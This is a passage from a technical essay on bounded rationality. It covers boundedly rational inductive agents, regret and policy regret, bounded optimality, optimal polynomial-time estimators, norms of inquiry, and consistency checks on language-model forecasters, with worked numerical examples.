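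These conditions solve the problem of the agent that keeps taking $5 when it could take $10. Suppose the two options give rewards of 0.5 and 1, and one hypothesis recommends taking the $10 and promises a reward of 1. Every test of this hypothesis yields the promised reward, so its record is always zero and the agent can reject it only finitely often. The agent must therefore estimate 1 from some round onwards, and it will overestimate unless the proportion of rounds in which it takes the $10 approaches 1.

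The condition on records tolerates any finite shortfall. Suppose a hypothesis promises a reward of 1 in each of its first million tests and delivers 0 each time, but is accurate in every later test. Its record stays at −1,000,000, which is finite, so the agent can't reject it forever.

An agent that ignored promises and followed whichever hypothesis had earned the most per test could favor a worse hypothesis, because the tests may take place in different circumstances. Suppose the agent picks a number from a menu and receives that number as its reward. One hypothesis always picks the largest number, and another picks the smallest number above 0.5 if there is one. If the agent tests the first on the menu {0.2, 0.4} and the second on the menu {0.6, 0.9}, the first earns 0.4 and the second 0.6, although the first never does worse on the same menu. With promises, the first hypothesis can promise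 0.4 on one menu and 0.9 on the other, and the agent can check each promise separately.

### The repeated pi bet

In the repeated version of the pi bet, the agent chooses in round t between a sure payment and the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of pi. Suppose the sure payment alternates between 0.3 and 0.6, and the agent can't predict the digits better than chance. The best it can do is to take the digit when the sure payment is 0.3 and the sure payment when it is 0.6, which earns 0.55 on average. The following table adds the requirements one at a time:

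| Requirement added | Effect on the agent's estimates | Lowest possible average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No overestimation | Not too high on average | 0.40 |
| Cover "take the sure payment", which promises that payment | At least the sure payment | 0.45 |
| Cover "take the digit", which promises just under 0.5 | At least the sure payment or about 0.5, whichever is larger | 0.55 |

The ban on overestimation doesn't constrain the agent's choices. The agent can make the worse choice every time and earn 0.40, as long as its estimates are equally low.

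The sure payment always yields the reward promised by the hypothesis that recommends it, so the agent can reject that hypothesis only finitely often. The agent's estimates must then be at least 0.3 and 0.6 in alternate rounds, and it must earn at least 0.45 on average to justify them. It could still earn that much by always taking the sure payment.

The hypotheses that recommend the digit promise slightly less than 0.5, so that their records rise in the long run despite bad luck. For example, a hypothesis that promises 0.49 has a record of about +100 after 10,000 tests, and chance typically moves this by only about 50 in either direction. The record goes to plus infinity, so the agent must eventually estimate at least 0.49. Hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on raise this lower bound to 0.5 in the limit. The agent's estimates then average at least 0.55, and it can earn that much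 only by taking the better option in almost every round.

### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by constructing one. Each hypothesis has some wealth, initially zero. In every round, it bids its promise or all its wealth, whichever is lower. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Suppose the bids in one round of the pi bet are as follows:

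| Recommendation | Promise | Wealth | Bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the sure 0.3 | 0.30 | 2.00 | 0.30 |
| Take the digit | 0.49 | 1.50 | 0.49 |
| Take the digit | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The second hypothesis wins, and the agent takes the digit with an estimate of 0.49. If the digit is 1, the winner's wealth rises by 0.51, and otherwise it falls by 0.49. The third hypothesis promises the most, but it can't win because it has lost too much wealth on earlier promises.

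Every hypothesis also receives an allowance each round, so even one with a terrible record gets another chance. In round n, the ith hypothesis on the list might receive 1/(n × i²). Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity, but the average total allowance per round goes to zero.

The agent overestimates by exactly the amount that winning hypotheses lose. No hypothesis can bid more than it has, so these losses can't exceed the total allowance. That total is about 12 after 1,000 rounds, which limits the average overestimate to about 0.012 per round. After a million rounds the total is about 24, and the limit falls to about 0.000024.

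The agent also covers every hypothesis. If it rejects a hypothesis, that hypothesis had too little wealth to bid its full promise, so its wealth was below 1. It must therefore have lost all but less than 1 unit of its total allowance in tests. Since the allowances sum to infinity, the record of any hypothesis that the agent rejects infinitely often must go to minus infinity.

The allowances determine how fast the agent learns. With the formula above, the tenth hypothesis needs about 10⁴³ rounds to receive enough to bid 1, although it can win sooner if the other bids are low. Replacing n with √n in the formula reduces this to about 2,600 rounds. But the total allowance by that round is then about 165 instead of 14, so the agent may waste much more on bad hypotheses. In an interview with Filan (2023), Oesterheld describes this as a balance between reaching a good hypothesis early and limiting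 the time spent on nonsense, some of which the agent still tries after it has found the good hypothesis.

### How much extra time the agent needs

Apart from running the hypotheses, the auction only has to find the highest bid and update each participant's wealth. It doesn't need the fixed-point search that makes the logical induction algorithm so slow. The agent can also introduce hypotheses arbitrarily slowly. If each hypothesis takes O(g(t)) time, the agent can run in O(g(t)q(t)) time for any easily computed function q that grows without limit. For example, it can cover every hypothesis that runs in O(t²) time using on the order of t² log log t steps.

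The extra factor is necessary. Suppose an agent ran in O(g(t)) time and covered every hypothesis that also runs in O(g(t)) time. One such hypothesis could run the agent and, whenever the agent has at least two options and estimates less than 1, recommend an option that the agent doesn't take and promise 1. It would promise 0 in all other rounds. The agent would reject this hypothesis whenever it promised 1, but would never test it in those rounds. Tests in the other rounds couldn't lower the hypothesis's record, because rewards are never negative. So the agent would fail to cover the hypothesis if it promised 1 in infinitely many rounds.

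This is Putnam's diagonal argument again, but the extra time needed here is very small. In the earlier example, by contrast, the time-limited version of Solomonoff's mixture took 4ⁿ steps to dominate predictors that take O(2ⁿ).

### What the agent is sure to earn

If an efficient hypothesis can identify an option in each round and compute a minimum reward for it, a BRIA earns at least the average of those minimums in the limit. The hypothesis that recommends the option and promises the minimum never promises more than the option yields, so the agent can reject it only finitely often.

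Oesterheld and colleagues interpret this as protection against schemes to extract money. If the agent can always decline an offer and receive 0.5, no series of offers can keep its average below 0.5 forever. This protection is weaker than logical induction's, because it limits only the average loss. An agent that loses 0.5 in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has lost 10 after a million rounds, or 0.00001 per round, but its total loss grows without limit.

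When payoffs are pseudorandom, the agent earns at least their mean. In this theorem, payoffs count as pseudorandom with a given mean if no program that runs within some time limit can select in advance an infinite series of rounds in which they average a different value. The time limit must be long enough for the agent itself to run, not only the hypotheses, because the agent chooses when to run tests.

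An agent that can predict payoffs better than its hypotheses can use this freedom to test them unfairly. Suppose the sure payment is always 0.3, and the agent has just enough time to compute the binary digits of pi, but none of the hypotheses has enough. The agent takes the sure payment in almost every round, with an estimate that falls slowly towards 0.3, and occasionally takes the digit when it knows that the digit is 0. A hypothesis that promises 0.49 for the digit then falls short by 0.49 in every test, so the agent may reject it forever. This agent is a BRIA and earns 0.3 on average. It would have earned 0.5 by always taking the digit, and 0.65 by taking the digit when it was 1 and the sure payment otherwise.

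The auction would not behave like this, because it tests a hypothesis whenever that hypothesis wins. But the criterion permits such behavior, so satisfying the criterion is not enough to show that an agent makes good use of what it can compute.

### Cooperation and unfair tests

The freedom to choose tests has even larger effects in games. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose a player's rewards are:

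| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.75 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 0.25 |

A player who defects is sure of at least 0.25, so two BRIAs that consider a few simple hypotheses must each average at least that much. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem: for any mixture of outcomes that gives both players more than they could guarantee with a fixed action, some pair of BRIAs converges to a mixture arbitrarily close to it.

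For example, suppose both agents always estimate 0.5. In 90 percent of rounds, both cooperate and neither tests a hypothesis. In the remaining rounds, which the hypotheses can't predict, one agent tests either cooperation or defection while the other defects. A tested hypothesis earns at most 0.25, so any hypothesis that promises more than 0.5 falls short of its promise by more than 0.25 per test. The agents can therefore reject all such hypotheses, including one that recommends defecting and promises 1. If each agent tests each action equally often, both earn about 0.71 on average, well above their estimates.

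Folk theorems for repeated games also allow cooperation, but the players in those games cooperate because they care about future rewards. A BRIA tries to maximise only its reward in the current round, so the theorem concerns cooperation in what is, for the agent, a one-shot game. Regret minimisers must learn to defect in this setting.

Whether this is an advantage depends on why the agents cooperate. If an agent plays an exact copy of itself and neither randomises, both always make the same choice. Cooperating then always earns 0.75 and defecting 0.25, so following the hypothesis that recommends cooperation and promises 0.75 always earns the promised reward. The criterion requires the agent to cooperate in almost every round, which seems right, because the agent has never earned more by defecting.

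When the agents are different, cooperation in the example depends on an arrangement in which they test defection only when it will do badly. A similar arrangement can support a very unequal outcome. If one agent always cooperates and the other cooperates 40 percent of the time, the first averages 0.30 and the second 0.90. This mixture also satisfies the theorem, although the first agent's regret is large.

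In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld says that the agents in his experiments generally learned to defect, though their hypotheses were fairly simple and not aimed at coordination. A hypothesis can undermine cooperation by recommending defection based on something the other agent's hypotheses don't use, such as the colour of a pixel on a wall, so that its agent defects while the other cooperates. Results about games differ between versions of the theory, and some lead to Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Oesterheld was still unsure whether agents that are not exact copies could learn to cooperate without special arrangements.

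This permissiveness is therefore a weakness in a standard for judging agents. A more informative criterion would require fair tests and then determine which agents could cooperate.

### The Simplified Adversarial Offer

Regret and the BRIA criterion conflict most clearly when the environment can predict the agent. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, the agent chooses between a sure 0.5 and a gamble that pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this problem, chooses the sure payment, and 0 otherwise. If a deterministic agent knows it will take the sure payment, it knows the gamble would pay 1 and should take the gamble, but if it knows it will take the gamble, it should take the sure payment. So a deterministic agent that knows its own choice cannot choose the option it knows to be best.

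A BRIA avoids this difficulty. If it is deterministic, it earns nothing whenever it takes the gamble, while following the hypothesis that recommends the sure payment and promises 0.5 always earns the promised amount. It must therefore take the sure payment in almost every round.

But this agent has high regret, because the gamble would have paid 1 in each of those rounds if the agent could have taken it without changing the program's prediction. The regret of a deterministic agent depends on how often it takes the sure payment:

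| Rounds in which it takes the sure payment | Average reward | Always taking the sure payment | Always gambling | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

No deterministic agent can have an average regret below 0.25. The agent that achieves 0.25 also earns only half as much as the BRIA.

Here too, low regret becomes possible if the agent can toss a coin that the environment can't predict. If the agent chooses each option with probability 0.5, the gamble pays 0.5 on average, and the agent has no expected regret. But minimising regret still doesn't maximise reward. An agent that takes the sure payment with probability 0.75 earns 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.56 on average, but has a regret of about 0.19, since always gambling against the same predictions would have earned 0.75.

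Oesterheld and colleagues grant that artificial agents can almost always randomise independently in practice. To predict an agent's choices, an adversary might need the exact state of the machine and the exact content of any video it receives. Oesterheld and colleagues still don't want a theory of rational choice to depend on independent randomisation. Oesterheld told Filan that he could perhaps live with that assumption. His stronger objection is that regret depends on the actions an agent takes, not on whether it chose good probabilities for them.

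### A Newcomb-type problem

In Newcomb's problem, a player can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing a small sum. A predictor has put a larger sum in the closed box only if it expected the player to take that box alone. Taking both boxes always adds the smaller sum, but people who take only the closed box usually leave richer. Oesterheld and colleagues consider a version with two options, A and B, whose values depend on the probability p that the agent chooses A. Option A is worth 1/4 + p/2, and option B is worth p/4 more.

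The agent chooses B with probability 1 − p, so its expected reward is

1/4 + p/2 + p(1 − p)/4.

B is never worse than A for a given p, so always choosing B would have earned 1/4 + p/2 + p/4. Subtracting the expected reward from this leaves a regret of p²/4.

| Probability of choosing A | Expected reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Both the reward and the regret rise with p. An agent that minimises regret therefore always chooses B and gets 0.25, the lowest possible reward. In another version, A and B both give a reward of 1/4 + p/2. Every agent then has zero regret, although always choosing A still gives three times the reward of always choosing B.

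A BRIA that doesn't randomise earns 0.75 whenever it chooses A, so it must learn to choose A. But a BRIA that chooses A only at random, with probability 0.01, earns 0.255 each time it chooses A and 0.2575 each time it chooses B. A hypothesis that promises 0.75 for A therefore appears to overestimate the reward in every test. A randomising agent can satisfy the criterion while almost always choosing B, because its tests don't show what it would earn by choosing A consistently.

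Philosophers disagree about the rational choice in Newcomb's problem. Causal decision theory evaluates a choice only by its effects. The choice comes too late to affect the prediction, so the theory recommends B. Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence about the prediction and recommends A. Oesterheld and colleagues note that BRIAs generally choose as evidential decision theory recommends. A causal decision theorist can reply that the low reward is the predictor's doing and doesn't show that the agent chose badly.

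### Regret when the environment reacts

A less controversial reply from regret theorists is to change the comparison. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) argues that ordinary regret loses much of its meaning when the environment reacts to the agent. Ordinary regret compares the agent with a rival that makes different choices, while the environment still reacts to the agent's choices. An algorithm could then achieve low regret by causing the environment to make every option bad, which would amount to "learning how to make its competitors look bad".

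They propose policy regret, which compares the agent's loss with what it would have lost if it had followed the rival from the start and the environment had reacted to that. In the Newcomb-type problem, always choosing A earns 0.75 and always choosing B earns 0.25, so an agent that always chooses A has no policy regret.

Low policy regret isn't always achievable. Suppose the agent has two options and its first choice determines all its later losses. The environment imposes a loss of 1 in every later round if the agent first chooses the option it was more likely to choose. The agent's expected loss over T rounds is then at least about T/2, while always taking the other option would have lost nothing. Its ordinary regret is zero, because after the first round both options give the same loss.

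Arora and colleagues show that the problem is manageable if payoffs depend only on the agent's current choice and the m choices before it. The agent divides the rounds into batches and repeats one option throughout each batch. After the first m rounds of a batch, the payoffs are the same as if the agent had always chosen that option, so the agent learns how well a constant policy would do. If an algorithm's ordinary regret grows as √T, its policy regret with suitable batches grows as T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, with m = 1 and batches of about 100 rounds, the policy regret would be roughly 20,000, or 0.02 per round.

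Policy regret can also reveal mistakes that the BRIA criterion permits. Suppose option A pays 0.75 if the agent chose A in the previous round and 0.25 otherwise, while B pays 0.25 more than A would in the same round. Always choosing A earns 0.75 per round, and always choosing B earns 0.5. But B is better in any single round, and a hypothesis that recommends B can promise exactly what B will pay. A BRIA must therefore learn to choose B, and ends up with a policy regret of 0.25 per round.

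*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) is about whether having no policy regret implies having no ordinary regret. It doesn't in this example, where the two kinds of regret can't both be low. An agent that always chooses A has no policy regret, but its ordinary regret is 0.25 per round.

### Long-term plans and coherent beliefs

The BRIA does badly in that example because the theory is myopic. If decisions come in separate episodes of, say, ten steps, the agent can treat a plan for a whole episode as a single option. For a task that never restarts, Oesterheld suggests in the interview that hypotheses could bid for the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less. But a hypothesis with a good 100-step plan might lose control halfway through to a bad hypothesis that bids more, so it would have to lower its own bid to account for that risk.

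Letting hypotheses buy control of a whole plan creates other problems. Suppose a plan pays 0.9 if a fair coin lands heads and 0.3 if it lands tails, and a hypothesis pays 0.6 for the right to the reward. If it has to sell to any higher bidder, a rival can wait for the toss and offer 0.61 only after heads. The original hypothesis then receives 0.61 after heads and 0.3 after tails, an average of about 0.46, so it loses money on a plan it valued correctly. If hypotheses don't have to sell, one that starts out rich can buy control for long periods and keep better ones out.

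The theory also has no counterpart to the coherence of logical inductors. A logical inductor can evaluate an untrusted trader while risking almost nothing by letting it make tiny bets, whereas a BRIA can evaluate a hypothesis only by doing what it recommends. If a BRIA must give probabilities for coin tosses, it will therefore give every available answer infinitely often, though it will say 0.5 in almost every round. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified criterion would imply coherence. Some later sketches, still informal, combine an auction for actions with a prediction market for beliefs.

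The guarantees also hold only in the limit, as they do for logical inductors, and a single test could be disastrous long before then. However, the theory gives a general method for constructing an agent, whereas finding the best program that fits within given limits is usually hard.

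## Choosing the program that does best on average

We can use the best program that fits within given limits as the standard of rationality, even if that program is hard to find. We specify a machine, a set of problems and the probability of each problem, and call an agent rational if no other program for that machine has a higher expected payoff than the agent's. Expected payoff combines a program's results on all the problems into a single number, so we can rank almost any two programs, whereas dominance leaves most pairs unranked.

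### From the best deliberation to the best program

In 1971 I. J. Good distinguished type I rationality, which is ordinary maximisation of expected utility, from type II rationality, which also takes the cost of deliberation into account, as Savage wanted. In the choice between a sure 0.6 and a digit of pi, suppose an agent thinks the digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Computing the digit first at a cost of c has an expected value of 0.8 − c, so a type II agent computes it only if c is below 0.2.

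In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian object that finding the best deliberation is itself a computation, often harder than the original problem. A chess program has time to examine only some of the positions that could follow from each move. A type II rational program would examine whichever positions led it to the best move before its time ran out, but working out which positions those are could take far longer than choosing a move. If that work also counts against the program's time, the program must also decide how much of it to do, and so on. The philosopher David Thorstad calls this the regress problem in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*.

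Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by evaluating whole programs instead of single decisions. Let V(l, M, E) be the expected utility of running program l on machine M in a set of environments E with given probabilities. A program is bounded optimal if no other program that M can run has a higher V. Russell and Eric Wefald had given an informal version of this definition in 1991. The definition needs no separate penalty for thinking time, because V already reflects the consequences of thinking too long and acting too late.

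A best program always exists if the machine's memory is finite. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2 to the power 67,108,864 different programs, and at least one of them must have the best expected results in tournament chess against a given population of grandmasters, though nobody knows which. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) still describes the two main formal approaches to bounded rationality in much the same way. One adds a penalty for using resources to the objective, and the other looks for the optimum within a restricted class of solutions.

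### An agent with three rules

Russell and Subramanian illustrate the definition with an agent that has three rules for choosing an action. Rule A takes 2 seconds and its recommendation is worth 0.2 on average, rule B takes 5 seconds and is worth 0.5, and rule C takes 7 seconds and is worth 0.7. The agent runs its rules in a fixed order until a deadline, which is equally likely to fall at any time in the next 10 seconds. It then follows the best rule it has finished.

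| Program | Value of the action if interrupted | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 from 2 seconds | 0.16 |
| B | 0.5 from 5 seconds | 0.25 |
| C | 0.7 from 7 seconds | 0.21 |
| A, then B | 0.2 from 2 seconds, 0.5 from 7 | 0.25 |
| A, then C | 0.2 from 2 seconds, 0.7 from 9 | 0.21 |

B alone and A followed by B are both bounded optimal. If the deadline were always at 8 seconds, C alone would be best.

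They also simulated a mail-sorting machine that has to read each postcode before the next letter arrives. It could use 40 neural networks with running times from 1 to 40 seconds, and slower networks were more accurate. At six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks performed about 7 percent better than the best single network on the same hardware. The advantage grew as arrival times became less regular.

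An optimal sequence can always run its rules in order of increasing quality, which leaves about 2⁴⁰, or a trillion, sequences to consider. Russell and Subramanian's algorithm finds the best one in a number of steps proportional to n²L, where n is the number of rules and L is their total running time. Here n²L is about 1.3 million. But the algorithm only arranges ready-made rules whose quality is already known, which is far easier than searching over all programs.

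### Allowing for a faster machine

The exact optimum can change with small details of the machine, so Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard. A program is asymptotically bounded optimal if, for some constant k, it does at least as well on a machine k times faster as any program does on the original machine. The comparison uses each program's worst case among environments of a given complexity, and must hold at every sufficiently high level of complexity. The program being assessed gets the extra speed, whereas in Garrabrant's theorem about predictors with the same time limit, a rival could always take a constant factor more time.

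This allowance lets a single program work for every distribution of deadlines. In the three-rule example, the best programs for fixed deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds are doing nothing, A, A and C, respectively. The universal program runs these one after another. On a machine four times faster, it finishes A after 0.5 seconds and C after 2.75 seconds. At every possible deadline, its action is at least as good as that of A followed by B on the original machine. Its expected utility is about 0.55, compared with 0.25. On the original machine, its expected utility would be only 0.16.

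The factor of four comes from the doubling. If a rival acts after t seconds, one of the deadlines on the list is at least t and less than 2t, and the deadlines up to and including that one add up to less than 4t. So four times the speed is enough to make up for not knowing the deadline, though not for being unsure which problems will come, because the value of each rule is already an average over problems.

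### Optimal polynomial-time estimators

Kosoy and Appel (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, apply the same approach to forecasts. They begin with an example in which a friend sees the number 7614829 on a passing car's licence plate, claims it is composite and offers odds of 10 to 1. About one in 16 numbers of this size is prime. This one isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which multiplies the chance that it is prime by 2 × 3/2 × 5/4, to about 24 percent. The bet is worth taking if that chance is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. The number is 271 × 28,099, so the bet loses, but accepting it still seems reasonable for someone who couldn't factor the number in their head.

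To make this precise, suppose someone draws a question x of size k at random from a fixed distribution, and let f(x) be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. A polynomial-time forecaster P is optimal if every polynomial-time rival Q satisfies

E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + ε(k),

where E is the average over questions and ε(k) shrinks faster than 1/kᵈ for every d. P may make large errors, as long as no efficient rival makes noticeably smaller ones. (Primality itself is a poor example for large k, because a polynomial-time test can settle it.)

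A better example uses a one-way function f, which is easy to compute but hard to invert. The forecaster sees f(x) and y, where x and y are random strings of k bits, and must predict whether x has an odd number of 1s in the positions where y has a 1. If no two strings have the same value of f, then f(x) and y determine the answer. But no polynomial-time method can predict it noticeably better than a coin toss, so always forecasting 0.5 is optimal, as Kosoy and Appel prove. Always forecasting 0.9 fails the test, although Wald's criterion allowed that forecast for remote digits of pi.

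### When an estimator needs advice

Kosoy and Appel's most general existence theorem covers every distribution of questions, but it gives the estimator "advice", a short string that can depend on the size of the question but not on the question itself. The proof uses the advice to name the best short program for each size and time budget. *Optimal predictor schemes*, an earlier post about the same idea, calls a similar construction "rather trivial". Much of the difficulty is in defining "small error" so that the theorem is true. The error goes to zero only when averaged over time budgets on a very slowly growing scale, and the post's author acknowledges in a comment that no rule for choosing a single budget would guarantee this.

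The best short program may be impossible to compute. When it can be computed, Kosoy and Appel suggest thinking of the advice as the result of a slow calculation done beforehand, after which the estimator answers each question quickly.

A second theorem removes the need for advice when an efficient program can generate random questions together with their answers. For example, it is easy to multiply two random primes and ask whether the smaller one ends in 3, but answering from the product alone seems to require factoring it. The estimator generates some practice questions, tries every short program on them, and uses the one with the lowest squared error to answer the real question. With a time budget of a million steps per program, it tests about a million programs, each at most 19 bits long, on 722 practice questions. This could take 7.6 × 10¹⁴ steps, even though programs that short can't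 do much.

Some problems have no optimal estimator without advice. Suppose the only question of size k is whether the 2ᵏ-th binary digit of pi is 1. "Always 0" and "always 1" are both efficient rivals, and one of them is exactly right for each k, so an estimator that nearly matches both must be almost exactly right about every digit from some point on. If no polynomial-time method can compute these digits, no optimal estimator exists, and a forecast of 0.5 fails even if the digits look completely random. If each question instead concerns a digit picked at random from positions 2ᵏ to 2ᵏ⁺¹, each rival is wrong about half the time and 0.5 can be optimal. So the criterion avoids requiring logical omniscience only when the distribution contains enough different questions of each size.

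### How the estimates behave like probabilities

Optimal estimators are calibrated if they have enough advice. Among the questions with forecasts between a and b, the proportion whose answer is yes lies between a and b, give or take √(ε/α), where α is the share of questions with forecasts in that range. If ε is 0.0001, the margin is 0.02 when a quarter of the forecasts fall in the range and 0.1 when 1 percent do.

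Other laws of probability hold approximately too. Under suitable conditions, adding the estimates for two mutually exclusive properties gives an optimal estimate of the probability that a question has one or the other. For properties A and B, dividing the estimate for "both A and B" by the estimate for B gives an optimal estimate of A among the questions where B holds, as long as B isn't too rare. Any two optimal estimators for the same problem also nearly agree on average, whereas two admissible forecasters can disagree completely.

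Limiting how much an efficient rival can improve on a forecaster also limits how much an efficient bettor can win from it on average. Suppose the bettor sees each question and forecast, buys S shares at the forecast price, with S between −1 and 1, and gains c per question on average. Then a rival forecaster could add cS to each forecast and reduce the mean squared error by at least 2c² − c² = c². (The rival may need a little advice to know how large c is.) So if no efficient rival can reduce the error by more than ε, the bettor's average gain is at most √ε. This limits only the average gain per question, so a bettor who faced enough questions of a given size could still win a large total.

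### Where the distribution comes from

The operator of a mail sorter can measure how often letters arrive and how often each network misreads a postcode. The distribution the licence plate came from is less clear, because the friend might have picked it at random or remembered a number with an obscure factor.

Kosoy and Appel prove that, with enough advice, an optimal estimator stays optimal when an efficient procedure gives some questions more weight, so the exact distribution matters less than one might expect. The permitted error grows as the average weight falls. If the bet covers only plates ending in 9, about a tenth of all plates, the permitted error is ten times as large. But this result doesn't constrain the estimator's answers to very rare questions. There are nine million seven-digit numbers, so changing the forecast for one of them changes the mean squared error by at most one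 part in nine million. An optimal estimator could therefore give any probability for 7614829, the number in the bet we wanted advice about.

The choice of distribution matters even more for an agent that might face any computable environment. Under Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, which is a distribution over environments, the best program can be one that does nothing. Bounded optimality ranks undominated programs only because someone has already supplied the probabilities of the environments.

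### Whether the designer has to be omniscient

For a single bet on the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi, the bounded-optimal program is again the one that simply names the better option, and its designer would need to know the digit to identify it. Evaluating programs instead of decisions therefore shifts the requirement of logical omniscience from the agent to the designer.

The designer could assign probabilities to the possible digits, but would need a standard for those probabilities. Testing is more promising when someone can check the answers to practice questions. Russell and Subramanian prove that if a designer learns rules within ε of the best available, and estimates their quality to within ε′, the program is probably within ε + 2ε′ of bounded optimal. With errors of 0.02 and 0.01, for example, it probably falls short by at most 0.04. The result requires the practice questions to resemble the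 ones the agent will face, and the designer still has to search for good rules.

The computation needed to find the best program matters little if designers finish the search before their machine sorts a billion letters, but much more if an agent has to improve its own program while it works. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that such an agent may have no stable optimum and may have to keep rewriting itself as its program becomes obsolete. Boundedly rational inductive agents don't need a distribution in advance, but their guarantees hold only in the limit. Bounded optimality applies to a particular machine over its actual lifetime, so a trillion bad rounds at the start would count against the machine's program.

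### Norms for inquiry

Some philosophers would keep the usual standards for beliefs and allow for limited resources only when judging how those beliefs are formed. In *Inquiry Under Bounds*, Thorstad (2024) develops this view from Herbert Simon's distinction between substantive rationality, which concerns what to believe or prefer, and procedural rationality, which concerns how to work that out. In *Inquiry under bounds (Part 3)*, a post about the book, he argues that an inquiry is right if it promotes the most value, which is a separate question from whether the resulting belief is rational. He suggests judging the value of an inquiry by what one can expect given the evidence.

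On this view, someone who declines to compute a remote digit of pi has inquired well if the answer isn't worth the effort. The same approach could settle how much logic a person is required to know. *Inquiry under bounds (Part 4)* discusses this using chess, where the rules determine the best move but nobody can feasibly calculate it. Thorstad accepts that rational inquiry can lead to irrational beliefs, and in *Inquiry under bounds (Part 5)* (2024) he holds that people could often have avoided such beliefs only by inquiring irrationally. He expects critics to say that this concedes too much to the traditional picture of rationality, and replies that conceding less would have serious drawbacks.

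The objection seems strong in the case of pi. Suppose two people sensibly decide not to compute a digit, and one gives it a 0.5 chance of being 1 while the other gives it 0.99. They have done the same inquiry, so norms for inquiry don't distinguish them. Both violate the traditional laws of probability, and if the digit is 1, the person who said 0.99 is closer to coherence. Thorstad could answer that his view is compatible with most leading theories of rational belief, and that one of those should explain what is wrong with 0.99. But that theory would have to include norms for beliefs about calculations one hasn't done, so limits on computation would affect the norms for belief after all. Tomat (2025), in *Bounded Epistemic Rationality and Norms of Inquiry*, observes that norms for both belief and inquiry have often failed to account for people's cognitive limits. Kosoy and Appel's criterion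 is one attempt at a norm for belief that accounts for such limits, though it applies to a method of answering many questions and not to a single credence.

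## Tests of language models and game-playing programs

Researchers have turned several of these criteria into tests of AI systems. Each criterion covers every bettor, sequence of losses or opponent in some class, but a test can try only a few of them. A test can therefore show that a system doesn't meet a criterion, but a system that passes might still fail in a case that wasn't tried. Criteria that concern only behavior in the limit are even harder to test, because no finite run can violate them.

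### Arbitrage against forecasters

A forecast about 2028 can't be scored until 2028. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, avoid the wait by asking language models several logically related questions and calculating how much a bettor could be sure of winning by betting against the answers. By the Dutch book theorem, a sure win is possible whenever the answers are incoherent.

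The bettor trades by moving the model's forecasts. Moving a forecast from p to p′ pays ln(p′/p) if the statement is true and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it is false. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to both A and not-A, and the bettor moves both to 0.5. If A is true, the bettor loses 0.182 on A and gains 0.223 on not-A, a profit of 0.041. If A is false, the bettor gains 0.223 on A and loses 0.182 on not-A, so the profit is the same.

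The arbitrage measure is the largest profit that the bettor can guarantee. For forecasts a and b on a statement and its negation, it is

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √(b(1 − a))).

The arbitrage measure is stricter near 0 and 1, where a small change in probability is a large change in the odds. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 for an event and its negation score about 0.01 on this measure, which is the threshold Paleka and colleagues use for failing a check. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 score 0.057, although their total is also 0.1 away from 1. The neutral degree of incoherence from the earlier section is 0.05 in both cases.

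Paleka and colleagues ran ten checks on eight models from 2024, using questions from prediction websites and news articles. They then compared the models' violations with their squared errors once the answers were known. The table gives some results for the news questions. A positive correlation means that models with larger violations tended to be less accurate.

| Check | Requirement | Failures by OpenAI's o1-mini | Correlation with squared error |
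|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P and not-P add up to 1 | 52% | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings get the same forecast | 53% | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If P implies Q, Q is at least as probable | 18% | 0.21 |
| Exclusive parts | "P or Q" equals P plus "Q but not P" | 63% | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P times "Q given P" equals "P and Q" | 66% | 0.71 |
| Chained conditional | The same rule for three statements | 54% | 0.75 |

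On the questions from prediction websites, the correlation was 0.92 for the conditional check and 0.60 for negation. Across all ten checks, it was 0.62 on those questions and 0.49 on the news questions. These figures are only slightly higher than the 0.55 and 0.38 for the models' error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. A second measure, which compares the violations with sampling noise, had stronger correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. The sample of models was small, and Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate.

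A forecaster that always answers 0.5 passes seven of the ten checks. It fails only the last three in the table, which also have the highest correlations on the news questions. This may be why those three were more informative, since a forecaster can pass the other seven without knowing anything.

If inconsistent forecasts tend to be less accurate, making them consistent might improve their accuracy. Paleka and colleagues tried this with a program that puts related questions to a model, finds the bettor's best prices and reports the new price for the original question. Applying the program repeatedly to GPT-4o mini made its forecasts more consistent on the checks the program used, but did not reliably make them more accurate or more consistent on the other checks tested.

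This is consistent with the accuracy theorem, which guarantees a better total score over the set of questions but allows the error on a single question to rise. If A is true, changing the forecasts for A and its negation from 0.6 each to 0.5 each raises the squared error on A from 0.16 to 0.25. The gains are also small. If a model's direct answer and the answer implied by its forecast for the negation are equally accurate on average and differ by 0.1, averaging them lowers the mean squared error by only 0.0025.

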